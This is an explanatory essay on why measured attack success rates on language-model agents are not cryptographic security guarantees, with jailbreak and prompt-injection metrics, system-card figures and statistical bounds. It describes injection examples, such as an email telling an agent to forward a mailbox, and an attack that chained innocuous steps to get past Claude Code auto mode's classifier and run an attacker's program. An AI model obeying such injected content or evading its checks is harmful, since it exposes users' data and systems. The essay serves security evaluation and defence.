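# Why empirical attack success rates do not behave like cryptographic security parameters

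## What do a security parameter and an attack success rate each claim?

An attack success rate is a different kind of claim from a security parameter, not a weaker version of one, although both look like the probability that something goes wrong. A cryptographer who describes a cipher as having 128 bits of security is claiming a limit on what any attacker with realistic resources can achieve, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as it appears to be. If a company reports that 0.56% of the attacks in a test of its language model succeeded, the figure covers only the attackers and attacks in that test.

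The difference matters in practice because companies now use language models as agents, meaning models that take actions through tools, such as reading web pages, running code and sending mail. Someone has to decide whether an agent is safe enough to access a mailbox or a payment system, and the available evidence is usually an attack success rate.

### How cryptographers state security

In 1955 the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency about a new method of encryption. He observed that an enemy who intercepts a fairly short stretch of ciphertext already has, in principle, enough information to determine the key. The cipher could still be secure in practice if the computation took long enough. Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* uses these letters to introduce the idea behind modern cryptography, that a designer need only make attacks infeasible,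 not impossible. To state this mathematically, cryptographers have to say what counts as a break, which attackers count as feasible, and how small a chance of success can be ignored.

They settle what counts as a break with a security game (also called an attack game), played between a challenger, who holds the secret key, and an attacker. In the standard game for encryption, the attacker picks two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker outputs a bit, 0 or 1, as a guess at which message it was. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, describe such games as two experiments. The challenger encrypts message 0 in Experiment 0 and message 1 in Experiment 1, while the attacker follows the same procedure in both. Write $W_0$ and $W_1$ for the events that the attacker outputs 1 in each experiment.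 The attacker's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = |\Pr[W_0] - \Pr[W_1]|.$$

An attacker who ignores the ciphertext and flips a coin outputs 1 half the time in both experiments and has advantage 0. An attacker who can read the message has advantage 1. If the challenger chooses between the experiments at random, the advantage is twice the distance between the attacker's rate of correct guesses and one half. An attacker who is right 75% of the time therefore has an advantage of 0.5. Subtracting one half removes the success rate that anyone can reach by guessing.

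The rules of the game fix what the attacker may see and ask for. They leave the attacker's method entirely open.

Cryptographers call an attacker efficient if it is an algorithm, possibly a randomized one, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter $n$. This number usually corresponds to key length, and the designer raises it to make every attack harder. Boneh and Shoup compare it to a dial that trades security against efficiency, since larger values also mean larger keys and slower encryption. They admit that "polynomial time" captures the everyday idea of feasibility only crudely. Informally, they picture the limit as 10,000 computers running in parallel for ten years, but the formal definition would also allow an absurd attack that takes $n^{1000}$ steps. The advantage of the definition is that an attacker who repeats an efficient attack a polynomial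 number of times still counts as efficient.

For a system in use, people more often quote bits of security. A scheme has $n$ bits of security if the best known attack takes about $2^n$ basic operations. The bits of security need not equal the key length. Rosulek points out that many schemes with $n$-bit keys have attacks that take only about $2^{n/2}$ operations. A designer who wants 128 bits of security from such a scheme needs a 256-bit key.

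### Why a negligible chance survives repetition

No scheme with a finite key can reduce the attacker's chance of success to zero, because the attacker might guess the key. Cryptographers therefore require this chance to be negligible. A function $\mu(n)$ is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, there is a point beyond which $\mu(n)$ stays smaller than $1/p(n)$.

The chance of guessing an $n$-bit key in one try, $2^{-n}$, meets this definition. It is smaller than $1/n^3$ from $n = 10$ onwards and smaller than $1/n^{10}$ from $n = 59$ onwards, and it eventually falls below one over any other polynomial. The function $1/n^3$ also tends to zero, but it is not negligible, because it never falls below $1/n^4$. Someone whose attack works with probability $1/n^3$ can run it $n^3$ times, which is still a polynomial amount of work. If the tries are independent, at least one succeeds with a probability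 of about 63%, however large the designer makes $n$.

A negligible probability does not give way like this, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose each try succeeds with probability at most $\mu(n)$ and the attacker makes $q(n)$ tries, where $q$ is a polynomial. The chance that at least one try succeeds is at most the sum of the separate chances, $q(n)\,\mu(n)$. Now take any polynomial $p$. The product $q(n)\,p(n)$ is also a polynomial, so beyond some point

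$$\mu(n) < \frac{1}{q(n)\,p(n)}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q(n)\,\mu(n) < \frac{1}{p(n)}.$$

That is the definition of negligible again, now for the whole series of tries.

Rosulek uses a small game to show what a claim about every attacker requires. A program tries to predict a random $n$-bit string, with a fresh string drawn for each prediction. An obvious strategy is to predict all zeros every time, which has at most a $q/2^n$ chance of being right at least once in $q$ tries. Rosulek warns that this calculation does not establish security, because it covers only one strategy. A further argument is needed to show that no program making $q$ predictions can do better than $q/2^n$. Tests of a language model measure only how well some chosen strategies did, so they do not supply that further argument.

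### Guessing a 128-bit key for a year

Take an attacker who can check $10^{12}$ keys a second and who keeps going for a year, never trying the same key twice. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets through about $3.2 \times 10^{19}$ keys. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible keys. The chance of having found the right one is

$$\frac{3.2 \times 10^{19}}{3.4 \times 10^{38}} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{-20},$$

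or about one in 11 quintillion. Rosulek priced large computations at the cloud rates of 2018. At those rates, and supposing that each guess takes 1,000 clock cycles, the year's work would cost roughly 112 million dollars.

Adding one bit to the key doubles the number of possible keys and halves the attacker's chance, to about one in 22 quintillion. To get back to the old odds, the attacker needs a second year or twice as many machines, while the key's owner has to store and handle a key that is less than 1% longer. Increasing the key to 256 bits, twice its original length, divides the attacker's chance by a further $2^{127}$.

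This calculation covers only guessing. A flaw in the cipher might allow a much faster way to find the key. The general claim about every efficient attacker therefore depends on assuming that no such method exists, and some assumptions of this kind have proved false.

### How developers count successful attacks on a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as help with malware. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal definition in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. The attacker takes a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and transforms it, perhaps by wrapping it in a role-play or scrambling the spacing. The model answers the transformed prompt. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, then returns "true" if the answer fulfils the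 intent of the original prompt. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because its wording may have changed too much for a comparison.

In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the model will read, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text asking the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent forwards them when the user asks it to summarise the inbox. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

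For both kinds of attack, the attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that succeeded, as decided by a stated judge. The phrase covers at least two quantities. Suppose a test has $K$ scenarios. For a jailbreak, a scenario is one harmful request. For a prompt injection, it is one task with a place where the attacker can put text. The attacker makes $N$ attempts at each scenario, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge counts attempt $j$ at scenario $i$ as a success and 0 if not. Then

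$$\text{attempt-level rate} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{scenario-level rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j} s_{ij}.$$

The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The maximum in the other formula equals 1 if any attempt at the scenario works, so the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. It is never lower than the attempt-level rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses different names for closely related quantities. ASR@1 is the expected share of requests that an attacker breaks with one attempt each, and ASR@N is the share with N attempts each.

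The two rates can be very different for the same model. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model's release, includes three prompt injection tests with many attempts per scenario. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking on and without extra safeguards.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Attempt-level rate | Scenario-level rate |
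|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Operating a graphical desktop | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Browsing the web | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) |

The coding and desktop tests have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but the roughly 45 coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while the roughly 15 desktop successes all came from one. Browsing has by far the highest success rate per attempt of the three but a much lower rate per scenario than coding, partly because the attacker had only ten attempts at each scenario. A reader who sees only "attack success rate: 0.56%" cannot tell that the attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios tested.

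Researchers have mixed up the two quantities in print. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The experimenters sampled 392 responses to each harmful request with the first method and picked the most promising one for the judge. They generated only one response per request with the second, so the figures do not show which method is better.

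### The two claims side by side

Written out with their quantifiers, the claims look like this:

- **Cryptography.** Assume that a certain problem is hard. Then for every efficient attacker there is a negligible function $\mu$ such that, for every $n$, the attacker's advantage is at most $\mu(n)$.
- **Attack success rate.** For these attacks, on these scenarios, with this judge, on this date, a fraction $r$ succeeded.

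The cryptographic claim covers attackers who choose their attack after the scheme is fixed. Boneh and Shoup treat the scheme's parameters as public and known to the adversary, so "every efficient attacker" includes those who study the finished design for years and build an attack for it alone. Strictly, the claim concerns what happens as $n$ grows and guarantees nothing about a particular key length. For systems in use, cryptographers therefore also use a concrete definition, under which a scheme is $(t, \varepsilon)$-secure if every attacker that runs for at most $t$ steps has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. This version is the closest to an attack success rate because it attaches numbers to one fixed system, but it still covers every attacker within the time limit.

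Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate, which is measured on a sample, as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is well defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals are included and how often each occurs, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. Unlimited testing would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an average over attacks that someone chose, and an average can hide the most important case. If one attack in 200 always works and the other 199 never do, the attempt-level rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who has found the working attack succeeds every time.

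The choice of scenarios also affects what an attack success rate means. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities, although the prompts were meant to test the rules of developers including OpenAI. A high success rate on prompts like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

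Judges also make mistakes, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of success, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. At the low rates that developers now report, false alarms can outnumber the real successes that the judge detects. If the true rate is 0.5%, a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and raises a false alarm on only 2% of failures gives a measured rate of 2.4%, nearly five times too high. The problem is smaller where a program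 can check whether the forbidden action took place, as in Anthropic's browsing test.

The date belongs in the claim because the system behind a product name changes. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 again gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attempt-level rate rose from 0.56% in the earlier report to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. In the new runs, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests could hand a request over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the older model served 57% of the requests to Opus 5 that received a valid response, which is very probably the main reason for the rise. Claude Sonnet 5, which never handed a request over, stayed at about 0.3% and 7 broken scenarios in both reports. Both sets of figures for Opus 5 are correct, but they describe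 different arrangements under the same name, less than six weeks apart.

Above all, the developer of a language model lacks anything that works like $n$. Anthropic can lower the attack success rate with probes, a safeguard layer that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the July coding test, probes cut the attempt-level rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4, a reduction by a factor of about three. A cryptographer gets at least as large a reduction against key-guessing by adding two bits to the key, knows the factor before building anything, knows that it applies to everyone who guesses keys, and can get it again by adding another two bits. The probes' factor of three was measured in one test against one attacker. On the desktop test, with extended thinking off, the same kind of probe made no measurable difference. The rate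 went from 0.39% to 0.43%, which is one more success in 2,800 attempts.

Changing the model does not give developers a predictable way to set the attack success rate either. In the July browsing test, without safeguards and with thinking on, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, although the three had scored within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on coding. When probes were combined with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, none of the 1,290 browsing attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. This is a good result against those attacks, but it does not let a developer predict how much a third layer would add, or how well the same two layers would work against someone who had studied them. A developer also could not establish a cryptographic figure by counting successes, because at a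 true rate of $2^{-64}$ it would take about 18 quintillion attempts on average to see even one.

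## How far does cryptography's own guarantee reach?

Nobody has proved that a practical cipher is secure against every efficient attacker. For schemes whose keys are shorter than the messages they protect, such a proof would also settle the open question of P versus NP, by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a particular problem that people have tried and failed to solve. The guarantee therefore depends on the problem, the proof and the software that runs the scheme, and attackers have exploited weaknesses in all three.

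### Turning an attack on the scheme into an attack on the problem

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a reduction. One example involves AES, the US government's standard cipher since 2001, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key. To encrypt a longer message in "counter mode", the sender applies AES to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and combines each output with the next block of the message. The assumption is that nobody without the key can tell AES from a random shuffle of all possible 128-bit blocks.

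Suppose a program A wins the encryption game from the previous section more often than guessing allows. A cryptographer can use A to build a second program, B, that tests whether a sealed box contains AES or a random shuffle. B takes A's two messages, picks one by flipping a coin, encrypts it with the box and gives A the result. If A identifies the message correctly, B outputs "AES", and otherwise "shuffle". If the box contains a shuffle, the ciphertext reveals almost nothing, so A is right about half the time. If the box contains AES, A is right more often, so B can recognise AES, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can. The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

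In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, with several colleagues, began putting numbers on such proofs, an approach known as concrete security. The $(t, \varepsilon)$ definition from the previous section, with its stated running time and advantage, belongs to this approach, which also counts the attacker's queries. For counter mode the bound is

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{CTR}}(t, \sigma) \;\le\; 2\,\text{Adv}_{\text{AES}}(t', \sigma) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2^{128}}.$$

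Here $t$ is the attacker's running time, $\sigma$ is the number of blocks the sender encrypts under one key, and $t'$ is slightly more than $t$, because B runs A and does a little extra work. The first term is the assumption about AES. The second arises because a shuffle never gives the same output twice, and over enough blocks the lack of repeats becomes noticeable.

After $2^{32}$ blocks, or about 69 gigabytes, the second term is only $2^{-64}$. Triple DES, an older cipher, has 64-bit blocks, so its denominator is $2^{64}$. After the same number of blocks, which is now about 34 gigabytes, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed in 2016 that this was a real danger by recovering a login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of Triple DES traffic, encrypted in a different mode with a similar limit.

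Putting numbers into a security proof can also show that it guarantees less than it seems to. Kyber is a method of agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, has standardised it as ML-KEM, and most web browsers now support it. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein points out that Kyber's documentation bases its security on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, but describes the theorem connecting the two as a "non-tight reduction" on page 19. In such a reduction, the algorithm B that solves the hard problem takes far longer than the attack A it is built from, or succeeds far less often. If the gap were a factor of $2^{40}$, a problem with 128 bits of hardness would guarantee only 88 bits for the scheme. The proof would not rule out an 88-bit attack, though such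 an attack might not exist.

### Why 40 bits can be enough

Some cryptographic protocols allow failure probabilities far larger than $2^{-128}$. For protocols in which two parties compute something together without revealing their data, designers commonly pair a computational parameter of 128 bits with a statistical parameter of only 40, which limits the probability of failure to about $2^{-40}$.

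In one such design, the first party prepares 40 encrypted copies of the program they want to run. The second party flips a coin for each copy to decide whether to open and inspect it, then runs the unopened copies. To cheat without getting caught, the first party has to corrupt exactly the copies that the second will leave closed. There are $2^{40}$ possible selections, so the chance of guessing the right one is about one in 1.1 trillion. A faster computer does not improve those odds, because the first party has to guess before the coins are flipped. A wrong guess exposes the cheating and ends the session.

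A 40-bit encryption key, by comparison, would be useless. Someone who has recorded a ciphertext can test keys against it in private for as long as they like, and the attacker from the previous section, who checks $10^{12}$ keys a second, would test every key in 1.1 seconds. The larger parameter is for work that an attacker can do offline, while the smaller one is for attacks that allow only one try, made while interacting with the victim.

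Even the smaller parameter has to suit the scale of use. If a service ran a million of these sessions a day and someone tried to cheat in every one, with a $2^{-40}$ chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about one in 3,000. A cautious operator might therefore choose 60 or 80 bits. Still, $2^{-40}$ is about six billion times smaller than the 0.56% success rate of coding attacks against Claude Opus 5. A developer also can't assume that an attacker gets only one try at a model, or has no similar model to practice on.

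### When the hard problem turns out to be easier

The worst recent failure was SIKE, another method for agreeing on a secret key that was meant to withstand quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a protocol from 2011. In early July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for new standards as a candidate for further study. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer. Larger keys would not have made SIKE secure, because the attacker's work grew only polynomially with key length. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH.

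SIDH hides a secret map between two elliptic curves. Finding such a map in general is a well-known hard problem, and the attack doesn't make it any easier. But in SIDH each party also publishes where its secret map sends certain points, and the attack needs this extra information. The designers had wrongly assumed that finding the map with this information was as hard as the general problem.

RSA with 1024-bit keys has weakened much more gradually. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. NIST rates this key size at about 80 bits of security and stopped approving it for new signatures after 2013. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge signatures and to factor keys of this size. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys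 of 2048 bits and more remain secure. According to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), one forgery takes four billion queries, and DeepMind reduced the computation required by a factor of 3.5, which is a loss of slightly less than two bits of security.

People outside the field could follow this decline as it happened. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics processors and factored an 896-bit challenge number, as Eisele (2026) describes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* The job took about 30 GPU-years of computation, equivalent to running roughly 1,100 processors for ten days. Anyone still using 1024-bit keys has had more than a decade's warning and can fix the problem by switching to a longer key.

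### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes for ciphers

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula, made of clauses with three variables each, can be made true. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some fixed $c > 0$. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside polynomial factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes

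$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation.

The factor multiplying $n$ in the exponent does eventually shrink, but slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the unknown constant hidden in the $O$, the factor is 1 for a formula with 65,536 variables, three quarters at $2^{64}$ variables, and one half at $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits.

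Finding the cipher key that turns a given message into its encryption can be written as a 3-SAT problem. For AES, the formula needs thousands of extra variables to describe the intermediate steps, and the new algorithm's running time depends on all of them, so trying the $2^{128}$ keys directly is still the better attack. Fortnow says the algorithm doesn't help with the Traveling Salesman problem for the same reason, since translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The designers of AES had not relied on the hypothesis either. Researchers mainly used it to show that other computing problems were hard, and Fortnow notes that those conclusions may still be true without it.

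The effect on public-key cryptography was greater, at least on paper. Until October, the best general attack on a well-chosen $n$-bit elliptic curve took about $2^{n/2}$ steps. Before the month ended, researchers in Bochum had posted an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential (kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*). The cryptographer Nigel Smart used ChatGPT to derive a similar attack on some lattice problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) calls the problem size at which the new method would overtake the old ones "astronomical" and does not claim a practical attack. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

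A separate result of 30 November shows even more clearly that a scheme's asymptotic security can fall without yet making the scheme easier to break in practice. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM that takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of each component of the lattice. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concluded that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the algorithm against the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, many more than known attacks need. The algorithm gains its advantage as $n$ increases, but ML-KEM keeps $n$ at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components.

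The textbook definition is not much use here. An attacker who needs $n^{\log n}$ steps does not count as efficient, because $n^{\log n}$ outgrows every polynomial, yet Aaronson is right to treat the result as a serious loss. People who use ML-KEM need to know how much computation the best attack takes at their parameter size, and how quickly that amount might fall. CIRG expects attacks to improve soon, and recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics.

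### Attacks that avoid the hard problem

Attackers often break a cryptographic design without solving the hard problem it relies on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents analyze published designs and found eight that lacked the security their designers claimed. One was a commitment scheme, the digital version of a sealed envelope, which its owner could open to reveal any message. Another was a voting protocol that did not let a coerced voter hide their vote. Every failure was "one level above the assumption", meaning that the problem was still hard but the design did not use it properly.

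Software adds further risks. The security game gives the attacker only specified messages, but a real device can also leak information through its timing, power use and errors. Suppose that a server checks a secret 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A forger who can measure the delay learns the first byte after at most 256 tries, then moves on to the second. The whole code takes at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ tries, plus repeats to average out noise, while blind guessing would take up to $2^{128}$. Cryptographers call such a leak a side channel. The proof that nobody can forge the code is still correct, but it covers only attackers who cannot measure the delay.

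Faulty key generation can make even a long key easy to guess. In 2006 a maintainer of the Debian operating system removed some lines of code that fed randomness into OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Until someone noticed in 2008, affected machines chose each key from only 32,768 possibilities for a given type and length, which gave 15 bits of security however long the key was.

### Is cryptography also just unbroken so far?

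These failures give some support to the objection that a cipher is only unbroken so far, as a model may be. Cryptographers concede this point about ciphers. In a 2023 mailing-list discussion, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Bas Westerbaan said cryptography is designed in the hope that breaking it takes a minimum amount of computation, and added, "We've been wrong in the past." The main evidence that a problem is hard is that many people have failed to solve it. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), calls these failed attempts worth noting but "not mathematical evidence".

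AI has weakened that evidence. HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on it in about 60 hours, as Anthropic reported in July 2026. The work needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations for the smallest version, which is only a test case. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$, which is still far out of reach (The Hacker News, 2026). The public record is also incomplete. US agencies warned on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). According to Zvi (*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, 2026), the discoveries came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has published them.

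When the same models fail to break a cipher, that is also evidence for the cipher's security. Mythos improved an attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, considers the model's failure to find anything stronger perhaps more significant. CIRG likewise counts Anthropic's lack of progress against unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

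Failures like these can accumulate because everyone is attacking the same problem. In lattice encryption, one publishes a random matrix $A$ and a vector $b = As + e$, where $s$ is a secret vector, $e$ is a vector of small random errors, and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed number $q$. The basic conjecture is that nobody can efficiently tell $b$ from a random vector. A student can generate an example and check a proposed solution in seconds. *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (Green, 2026) estimates the effort spent on such problems from 2,877 pieces of public research by about 3,240 people. By that estimate, lattices have received about 1.7 times as much effort as elliptic curves.

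The developer of an agent has to assume, roughly, that no text an attacker could put in an email will make the model forward the user's mailbox. This assumption is about billions of numerical weights produced by training, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. The developer replaces the model within months, and even years of failed attacks on the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. Researchers also have no reduced versions of the model, comparable to seven-round AES or 896-bit RSA, on which to track how close attacks are to breaking the full system.

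Comparing Claude Opus 5 to a cipher that is unbroken so far is too generous, because Anthropic released the model knowing that some attacks worked. By contrast, HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme from NIST's process, as Birch (2026) notes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, although nobody could yet attack the versions intended for use.

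## What does a low or zero attack success rate in a test show?

In some tests, every attack fails. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, for individual and team plans. Instead of asking users to approve commands one at a time, auto mode uses a classifier to check each tool call and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

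Nineteen days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in ten of fifteen attempts. Both results can be correct, because 720 failures don't rule out an attack that works.

### The bound from zero successes

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, an unbroken run of failures would be very unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of $p$ at which its chance drops to 5%:

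$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. For 720 attempts the bound is 0.42%. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of tests of this size would include at least one success. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound becomes 0.64%.

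The true rate could be zero or just under the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. If a model's true rate were 0.1%, 720 attempts would all fail about half the time.

### 720 attempts, but only 72 scenarios

Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios, which it withheld from Anthropic, ten times. Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than single runs of ten different scenarios, because a model that recognises an attack on the first run will probably recognise it on the other nine. If all ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent results and the bound would rise to 4.1%.

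Between the extremes, the answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between two runs of the same scenario. The effective number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho},$$

which is 720 when $\rho = 0$ and 72 when $\rho = 1$. Anthropic's desktop test of Claude Opus 5, in which one of the 14 scenarios produced every success, offers a rough idea of a realistic value. Its results correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.07. With the same correlation, the 720 auto mode attempts would be worth about 440 independent ones, for a bound of 0.7%. But 14 scenarios are very few to generalise from, and a test with no successes gives no way to estimate its own $\rho$. A cautious reader should use 4.1%.

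The 4.1% is an upper bound on the share of scenarios that an attacker would break at least once in ten runs. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so the test could easily have missed it.

There is also little reason to credit the classifier with the result. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks with auto mode off and no permission checks, the attacks succeeded in only two of 2,160 attempts across three Claude models, an average of 0.09%. At that rate, a classifier that did nothing would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of the same perfect score. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the models under test.

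The classifier did worse against attacks aimed at it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The same caution applies to the 0% from Trajectory Labs.

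### An attack from outside the test

Rehberger's attack began with a request to summarise a web page and led Claude Code through a series of actions that each looked harmless but together ran an attacker's program. He tried three versions against Opus 5, five times each. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that two versions worked three times each and the other worked four times, success rates of 60% and 80%.

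These samples are very small, so three successes in five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even the low end of that range is far above the more cautious bound of 4.1%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, it called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger concludes that the real boundary is isolation, meaning an operating system that keeps the agent away from valuable files and a network that limits where it can send data. Such a sandbox limits the damage whether or not anyone recognises the attack. Anthropic had taken a similar view, calling sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance"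 in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and acknowledging in the August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes another failure that a count of successful injections would not include. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

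A success rate of 60% or more can fit with a bound of 4.1% because the bound applies to the population of attacks that the test scenarios represent, in the proportions that the testers chose. Suppose attacks like Rehberger's make up a share $w$ of that population and succeed two thirds of the time. They add $\tfrac{2}{3}w$ to the overall success rate, which can stay below 4.1% as long as $w$ is less than about 6%.

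In this case $w$ may well have been zero. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections, and Rehberger's attack arguably isn't one, because Claude never obeys an instruction hidden in the page. Willison agreed when a reader pointed this out, and renamed the attack a "confused environment attack". Either way, the user's computer ends up running someone else's program. For the victims of an attacker who always uses such an attack, $w$ equals 1. If $w$ was zero in the test, more attempts from the same population would not have revealed the problem.

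Someone thinking about the design was more likely to notice such a gap. Two and a half weeks before Rehberger published, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation of the result. He also described a type of attack using a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

Engineers who test ordinary software have a milder form of this problem, because users do not usually choose inputs to make a program fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a test can predict a program's reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of its use. They add that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another.

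### How many tests would a very low rate take?

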